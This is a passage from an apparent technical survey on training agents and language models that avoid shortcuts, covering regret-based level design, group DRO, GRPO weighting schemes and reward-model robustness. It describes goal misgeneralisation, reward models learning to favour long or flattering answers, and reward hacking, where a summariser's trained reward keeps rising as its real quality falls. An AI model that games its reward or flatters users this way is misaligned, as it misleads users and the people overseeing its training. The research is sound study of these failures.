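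| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The last column gives the share of distinguishing levels at which *domain randomisation* (ordinary training on random levels) began to produce the intended behaviour. Below that share, agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones.

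The researchers compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) samples random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and trains the agent only on a stored set of the highest-regret levels. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

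Each method used one of two estimates of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current return from the highest return it has achieved on that level. The exact version subtracts the current return from the true maximum, which a search algorithm can calculate in these simple mazes.

The regret-based methods usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred among the randomly supplied levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas domain randomisation needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Every other method failed below some share, and PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

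Part of the advantage comes from extra computation. All methods used the same number of steps to update the policy, but the regret-based ones also ran the agent on candidate levels, which roughly doubled training time in the two cheese environments. But in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation with 1.5 billion steps was still less robust at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods with 200 million.

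The size of the effect also depends on how prominent the cue is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare.

### Where the method failed

The clearest failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so the agent rarely achieves a high return on them by chance. The estimated regret is then too small, as it can be in DRATS, and the adversary tends to select other levels. ACCEL probably made this worse by copying the wrong levels.

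No regret-based method can select a kind of level that never appears. When none of the randomly generated levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy goal, agents trained with the methods in the main experiments pursued the proxy. A version of ACCEL avoided this problem with edits that could create such levels, by separating the cheese from the corner or the dish, or by changing the numbers of keys and chests. Some agents trained with regret also failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

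Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried selecting levels by low return instead of regret. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents performed poorly even on ordinary levels, because many of the levels they trained on gave them no reward to learn from.

### Comparison with group DRO

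In both regret-based level design and group DRO, an adversary gives more weight to rare cases where a shortcut fails. Level design doesn't need group labels, because it uses the agent's regret to identify these cases, and it can supply as many of them as training requires.

The developer still has to know something about the cue. An adversary that can move walls but not the cheese will never expose a policy that heads for the corner, so the developer's choice of what the adversary can vary does part of the job of group labels. Regret also reveals only shortcuts that reduce the agent's return, so it would miss a needless web search that leaves the answer correct unless the reward penalises searching.

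The main requirement that group DRO does not have is an estimate of the best achievable return on each new level.

### Estimating the best achievable return

One way to estimate regret is to train a second agent on the same levels and measure how much its return exceeds the first agent's. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this second agent may get no useful learning signal, which makes the estimate poor. Training a new agent to the optimum on every candidate level gives a more accurate estimate but takes a lot of compute.

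*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examines two estimates of regret that are easier to compute. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than its value estimate, although a hard level tends to make it do worse. MaxMC uses the agent's highest return on the level so far, so it needs at least one good attempt. Both favour levels that the agent already solves often.

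Their alternative, *maximised negative advantage*, estimates regret from missed opportunities. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.2 at the start of a maze. Finding a key raises this to 0.7, but the agent leaves without using it. If these expectations are accurate and the maze contains no randomness, a return of at least 0.7 was possible, so the regret is at least 0.5. The estimate works even if the agent did not solve the level on that attempt. Mead and colleagues report that it improved all the design methods they tested. They also combined it with a generator that builds each level as the agent explores it, and this combination outperformed earlier methods by more in larger mazes.

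An agent can overestimate how well it can do on an impossible level, which would make the level look promising. Mead and colleagues therefore score any level that the agent has never solved as zero. This removes impossible levels, but also solvable ones on which the agent always fails.

Some recent methods select levels by *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, instead of regret, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score. The score peaks at a success rate of 50% and is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. That could be a weakness against goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that always runs past the coin has the highest possible regret but a learnability score of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability for this purpose.

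### When regret cannot fall any further

Using regret deals with levels that nobody can solve, but not with levels that the agent cannot tell apart. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the left end in one level and the right end in another. The agent cannot see which level it is in. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end, so the best it can do is guess, for an average of 0. A policy given the goal's location would get 1 on either level, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains.

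Suppose training also includes ordinary mazes worth 0.9, which the agent could learn to solve. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes, where regret is higher, and the agent never learns the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee weakens for the same reason when the agent cannot see the whole level. Once the agent's regret in deployment is below the regret it cannot avoid elsewhere, it may have no incentive to improve in deployment.

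The remedy is to solve the problem in stages:

1. Train the agent and the adversary on all levels until worst-case regret stops falling.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose.
3. Remove those levels and minimise worst-case regret on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

Beukman and colleagues proved that each stage preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the highest regret among the remaining levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure with a few stages and a single network.

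One test of ReMiDi used a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess, for ten times the reward or penalty. Guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7, while regret in the visible levels is at most 2. PLR therefore trained almost entirely on the guessing levels and failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi guessed as well as PLR, succeeding about 1 time in 64, and always chose the correct lever when the answer was visible.

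In a second test, simulated robots had to learn to walk, but the adversary could instead choose levels that required an arbitrary action the robots could not know. The table gives average returns on ordinary walking over ten runs.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Worst-case regret (PLR) | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
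| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Here regret was no better than return, because both adversaries concentrated on the guessing levels.

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to produce stagnation and gave the algorithms exact regret. They note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy can do well on every level or because rough estimates of regret keep the adversary from repeatedly choosing levels where regret can't be reduced. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can arise in which levels. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but in more complex ones an agent would probably have to learn it.

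## Worst-group training of language models

When a language model learns by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, a prompt corresponds to a level, and a complete answer is an episode. The model usually receives a single reward at the end of its answer.

That reward has two main sources. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with a reference solution. For tasks that depend on judgement, developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

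$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88%. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Both kinds of training usually include a penalty for moving far from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence.

### Where group weights can enter GRPO

GRPO, the algorithm in the tool-use experiment, works with either source of reward. For each prompt, it proceeds as follows:

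1. Write $n$ answers with the current model. These form the rollout set.
2. Give each answer a reward $r_j$.
3. Compare each reward with the others for the same prompt, which gives the answer's advantage $A_j$.
4. Make the words of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of answers with negative advantages less likely.

The advantage is the standardised reward:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon}$$

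Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the rollout set, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one of four answers is correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the advantage is about 1.73 for the correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

For step 4, GRPO maximises the following quantity, averaged over the rollout set:

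$$J_j = \frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{t=1}^{L_j} \min\big(\rho_{j,t}A_j,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{j,t},\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_j\big)$$

$L_j$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. The ratio $\rho_{j,t}$ is the model's current probability of token $t$ divided by the token's probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability.

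A developer can apply group weights at the start, by drawing more prompts from some groups, or after step 3, by multiplying the advantages. Multiplying the rewards instead would leave the advantages almost unchanged, because the rewards' mean and standard deviation would scale by the same factor. Sampling more answers per prompt in some groups makes the updates from those groups less noisy but does not by itself give the groups more weight.

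### Groups of people

People do not all prefer the same answers, and a model trained on pooled comparisons tends to follow the majority. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-group objective to this problem. Their method, group robust preference optimisation, builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves and needs no separate reward model. DPO measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does:

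$$h_\pi = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The loss on one comparison is $-\ln\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, where $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. With $D_g$ as the comparisons from group $g$, the group robust version is

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}\big[-\ln \sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big]$$

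The prompt gives the group, for example "Opinion of people in Nigeria on", and then the question. The model needs this label because two groups may prefer opposite answers to the same question.

The label also lets a sufficiently flexible model treat each group's prompts separately, so it does not have to sacrifice performance on one group for another. Ramesh and colleagues proved that, for a given reward function and an unrestricted policy, the ordinary optimal policy also solves the worst-group problem. The weights matter in practice because one network with limited capacity has to learn every group from limited data.

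The algorithm closely follows group DRO. It draws a comparison at random from the pooled data of $N$ comparisons, $N_g$ of which come from group $g$. If its loss is $\ell$, the group's weight $\alpha_g$ changes by

$$\alpha_g \;\leftarrow\; \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta_\alpha \frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right), \quad \text{then renormalise}$$

The model then takes a gradient step multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for how often each group is sampled. A group with a tenth of the data is sampled a tenth of the time, so each of its comparisons counts ten times as much. For convex losses, including when only the last layer is trained, the gap to the best worst-group loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

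Since optimising for the worst group can harm the average, Ramesh and colleagues also propose a compromise with a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The fixed weights $\mu_g$ define the average. With five groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi = 0.5$, each group gets between 10% and 60% of the weight. How to choose $\chi$ for a particular application is left open.

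Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, it did slightly better than fixed weights that corrected for size. It helped more when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some variants of the test, however, a version with a squared loss had a larger worst-group error in the rewards of its chosen actions than the same method without group weights. They attribute this to overfitting.

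The test on a real language model used Gemma-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, and survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. The groups were five countries:

| Country | Survey questions |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 |
| Egypt | 570 |
| India | 376 |
| China | 309 |
| Japan | 712 |

For each question, the country's most popular answer was the preferred one and a random alternative was the rejected one. The model first learned to give the popular answers, then trained on these pairs with the squared loss, $\big(h_\pi - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, which is less likely than DPO to make the model certain of every preferred answer.

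Over five runs, training with group weights lowered the worst group's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. The algorithm shifted weight to the two countries on which the model had done worst before this stage. Ramesh and colleagues present these results as plots and do not state the size of the improvement. The test sets were also small. With 10% of the data held out, China had about 31 test questions, so one question changed the accuracy for China by about 3 percentage points.

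This is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. DPO's loss comes from the same KL-penalised reward problem as RLHF, but the model trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never learns from answers it writes itself. The policy therefore doesn't change its own training data, which makes the experiments closer to group DRO on a labelled dataset. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, is closer to reinforcement learning. As Ramesh and colleagues describe it, the method learns a reward function for each subpopulation, then trains one policy to do well on the worst of them.

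Both methods aim to serve every group well. Neither targets a spurious cue, since a respondent's country is a legitimate reason for a different answer.

### Groups of problems by difficulty

Panaganti and colleagues applied group weights to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They trained Qwen3-Base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,100 mathematics problems. Their baseline, ordinary GRPO, gives every problem the same weight and samples the same number of answers for each, four in these experiments. They argue that this wastes effort on problems the model can already solve reliably.

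The groups are ten bins of problems based on *pass@8*, the probability that at least one of eight answers is correct. Bin 0 covers values below 10%, bin 1 covers 10% to 20%, and so on. The training system keeps a running estimate of each problem's pass@8 and moves the problem to another bin only when the estimate has clearly crossed a boundary. The groups need no human labels, but they change as the model improves.

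Problems in a high bin can still be hard. If the attempts are independent, a pass@8 of 60% to 90% corresponds to a success rate of only about 11% to 25% per answer, and problems in bin 0 have a success rate below about 1.3% per answer.

Panaganti and colleagues tested two methods separately. *Prompt-GDRO* adjusts the weight of each bin with a variant of GDRO-EXP3P. It keeps a smoothed score for each bin:

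$$S_b \;\leftarrow\; 0.88\, S_b + 0.12\,\bar\ell_b, \qquad \omega_b = \exp(0.65\, S_b)$$

Here $\bar\ell_b$ is the average loss of the bin's problems in the current batch. The method multiplies the advantages of each problem in bin $b$ by $\omega_b$, up to a limit of 15. A bin's total influence is therefore its weight times its share of the batch. If two bins have the same weight but contain 90% and 10% of the problems, the larger bin has nine times the influence of the smaller one. In group DRO, equal weights would give them equal influence. The training settings partly offset this imbalance by dividing the loss signal by the bin's share.

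*Rollout-GDRO* changes how many answers the model writes per problem and leaves the weights unchanged. Each bin gets between 2 and 12 answers per problem, with an average of 4 across the batch, so the total number of answers is the same as in the baseline. More answers help on hard problems because a problem gives no learning signal if all its answers are wrong. With a success rate of 10%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 34% with 4 answers and 72% with 12.

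Panaganti and colleagues also derived how to divide the answers to make the updates least noisy. If $v_b$ measures the noise from one answer in bin $b$, $p_b$ is the bin's share of the batch and $\bar n$ is the average number of answers, the best allocation is

$$n_b = \bar n\,\frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_k p_k\sqrt{v_k}}$$

Suppose two bins each hold half of the problems, with $v = 1$ and $v = 9$. If the average is 4 answers per problem, each problem in the quieter bin then gets 2 answers and each in the noisier bin gets 6, which lowers the noise measure by 20% compared with 4 for every problem.

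The paper calls the component that makes this choice an adversary, but the component helps the learner. It also does not solve a worst-group optimisation problem, because GRPO averages over the answers to each problem, so a problem with 12 answers has no more weight in the objective than one with 2.

### A loss that always averages to zero

Prompt-GDRO can find the bins that need work only if $\bar\ell_b$ is higher for those bins. According to the published formulas, the loss of a problem is

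$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(-J_j\big) + \beta_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_{\text{KL}} = 0.001$$

Before the first update on the answers it has written, the model is unchanged, so every ratio $\rho_{j,t}$ equals 1. Each $J_j$ then equals the advantage $A_j$, and the advantages add up to zero because they are standardised.

| Correct answers out of 4 | Error rate | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Average advantage |
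|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | – | 0 |

A problem that the model always fails has the same average advantage as one that it always solves. Only the KL term remains in the loss, and it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, not how well it performs. Even a divergence of 10 would add 0.01 to the loss and raise a bin's weight by less than 1%.

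Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same cancellation in a related problem. They wanted to protect training against errors in the reward model by letting an adversary alter that model within limits. But the advantages in a rollout set sum to zero for every reward model, so an adversary cannot reduce their sum. They call this the *zero-sum obstruction*. Their analysis uses Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction alone causes the cancellation, so the argument also applies to GRPO.

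Prompt-GDRO's weights could still vary for other reasons. If training takes several steps on the same answers, the ratios move away from 1. Suppose one of four answers to a problem is correct, and its tokens become 10% more likely while the wrong answers' tokens become 5% less likely. The loss is then about −0.065 before the KL term. This loss reflects how much the latest steps changed the model on that problem, which is different from how difficult the problem is.

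Dividing by a bin's share can also give a bin more weight simply because it is rare. If two bins had the same loss of 0.01, one with 1% of the problems would have a weight of about 1.9, and one with 50% would have a weight of about 1.01.

Panaganti and colleagues report that the weights varied, with bands of high weight on particular bins. They also report that the weights were initially centred on higher bins than the data, and that this gap closed as the model improved. The researchers interpret this as the adversary steering training towards problems the model is ready to learn. Equal weights would also produce a gap that closes, because their average bin number stays at 4.5 while most problems start in low bins and later move up. Equal weights would not produce the bands, so something must have influenced the adversary, but the formulas do not make clear whether it was difficulty.

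Rollout-GDRO has a similar problem. Its controller scores each number of answers by the same average loss, plus a penalty per answer that keeps the total within budget. The average advantage is zero whether a problem gets 2 answers or 12, so this signal does not measure the reduction in noise that motivates the method. The square-root formula describes how a controller with a noise-based signal should allocate answers. By a separate measure of noise, the controller's allocations were 23% to 37% better than giving every problem the same number of answers.

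An obvious fix is to give the adversary the unstandardised error rate. With Prompt-GDRO's settings, the weights of groups with error rates of 75% and 25% would then be in a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. But this would work badly with difficulty bins, because bin 0 would have the highest error rate by construction. At a success rate below 1.3%, at least 95% of rollout sets with four answers contain no correct answer, and multiplying their zero advantages by a larger weight has no effect. The fix makes more sense for groups defined by something other than success, such as the type of question and the presence of a cue.

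### Gains on mathematics problems

Both methods outperformed GRPO at every model size. The table shows pass@8 across the test benchmarks, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.7% | 55.7% (+9.7%) | 56.1% (+10.6%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.3% | 63.7% (+13.1%) | 62.3% (+10.6%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.0% | 67.6% (+9.0%) | 67.8% (+9.2%) |

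In absolute terms, the gains are 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points for Prompt-GDRO and 5.4 to 6.0 for Rollout-GDRO. The gains vary widely between benchmarks. With the smallest model, Prompt-GDRO raised average accuracy from 50.6% to 63.2% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only from 14.56% to 14.61% on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions.

Both training procedures performed better than ordinary GRPO, but the comparison does not show why. With no other baseline, the improvement could come from well-chosen weights or from any departure from uniform training. Controls with fixed bin weights and with randomly allocated answers would be useful, especially given the doubts about the loss signal. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, with no measure of variation between runs.

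A smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark directly measured how often the first answer was correct in the worst group. The rate was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler version of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The simpler version concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread it over about 24.

Neither method increases the average number of answers, but both need extra bookkeeping. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the advantage computation stage took 0.04 seconds per step with GRPO, 0.36 with Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 with Rollout-GDRO.

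None of these gains is evidence that the training protects against shortcuts. The bins separate problems by success rate, and a model that takes a shortcut can have a high success rate. In the tool-use experiment, the web-index cue triggered needless searches, which barely lowered accuracy on the easier mathematical questions. Almost all the easier questions with needless searches would be in the top bin, together with questions that the agent answered without searching.

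If a shortcut does cause wrong answers, the conflicting prompts may fall into lower bins and gain weight. Hard problems and those with a wrong reference solution would also gain weight, as with the errors that JTT upweights. Panaganti and colleagues did not test their models under distribution shift, and describe robustness to it as future work rather than a primary aim.

### Shortcuts in preference data and reward models

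Post-training data can contain spurious cues whether or not the training uses reinforcement learning. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods that learn from fixed data: *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers; DPO, which trains it on comparisons; and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), another preference-based method. The artificial tasks covered mathematics, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about a document. In each task, the degree of spurious correlation was either 10% or 90%.

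Stronger correlation often, but not always, lowered performance, and no method was best throughout. The two preference-based methods, DPO and KTO, were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context. On one instruction-following task, DPO's average accuracy across three Llama models fell from 40.1% to 37.1% when the correlation rose from 10% to 90%. At 90%, KTO scored 39.9% and supervised fine-tuning scored 32.9%.

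Another instruction-following task was too hard to be a very useful test of robustness. With a correlation of only 10%, Shuieh and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.0% for supervised fine-tuning and 0.2% for KTO. DPO averaged 11.9%, almost entirely because the smallest model scored 34.0%, while the other two scored 1.3% or less. The best training method can therefore depend on the model as well as the task.

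A reward model can also learn a shortcut, such as preferring long answers or answers that flatter the user. The worst-group objective applies here with little change:

$$\min_r \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}\Big[-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Ramesh and colleagues start from this formula and then remove the reward model. To reduce a reward model's reliance on length, a developer would group comparisons by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. A model that always scored the longer answer higher would get every comparison in the shorter-answer group wrong. For flattery, the groups could depend on whether the preferred answer agrees with an opinion the user has stated.

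Length is harder to handle than the background in Waterbirds, because longer answers are sometimes more complete and therefore better. Training for the worst group would reduce the reward model's reliance on length even where length is informative. A developer could compare answers that contain the same information at different lengths, but would have to collect or write them.

The policy can also produce answers very different from those that people compared, because it learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. The group DRO guarantee does not cover new kinds of answers, such as ones much longer than any in the data.

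Ono and colleagues measured how serious this movement can be. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts, and used a stronger reward model in place of human judges. Under Dr.GRPO, the share of its summaries that the stronger model scored above human-written ones rose from 15.7% to a peak of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% by the end of training. The reward that Pythia was trained on kept rising during this decline, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

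Their remedy, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to answers for which a small change in the reward model would turn a positive advantage into a negative one, or the reverse. Let $h_j$ be the reward model's internal features for answer $j$, and $\bar h$ their average over the rollout set. The smallest change to the reward model's last layer that can flip the sign, and the resulting weight, are

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}, \qquad \text{weight}_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

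With $\epsilon = 0.5$, an answer with $\Delta_j = 2$ keeps 75% of its advantage. One with $\Delta_j = 0.4$ has a weight of −0.25, so training pushes it slightly in the opposite direction. Because the adversary acts on each answer separately, the advantages no longer cancel.

SignCert-PO finished at 60.0% on the same task. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, it did slightly worse than Dr.GRPO, scoring 66.0% against 66.9%. The method does not use groups or identify which cue the reward model has learned, although Ono and colleagues suggest that wordy or formulaic answers with undeserved high scores often have a small $\Delta_j$.

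Developers can also train several reward models and optimise the policy against the lowest of their scores. This takes the worst case over reward models instead of groups of data. According to Ono and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that this offers little protection if all the models have learned the same shortcut. Grouping comparisons by length could expose a preference for long answers even if every reward model shared it, but the developer would already have to suspect that length was a shortcut.
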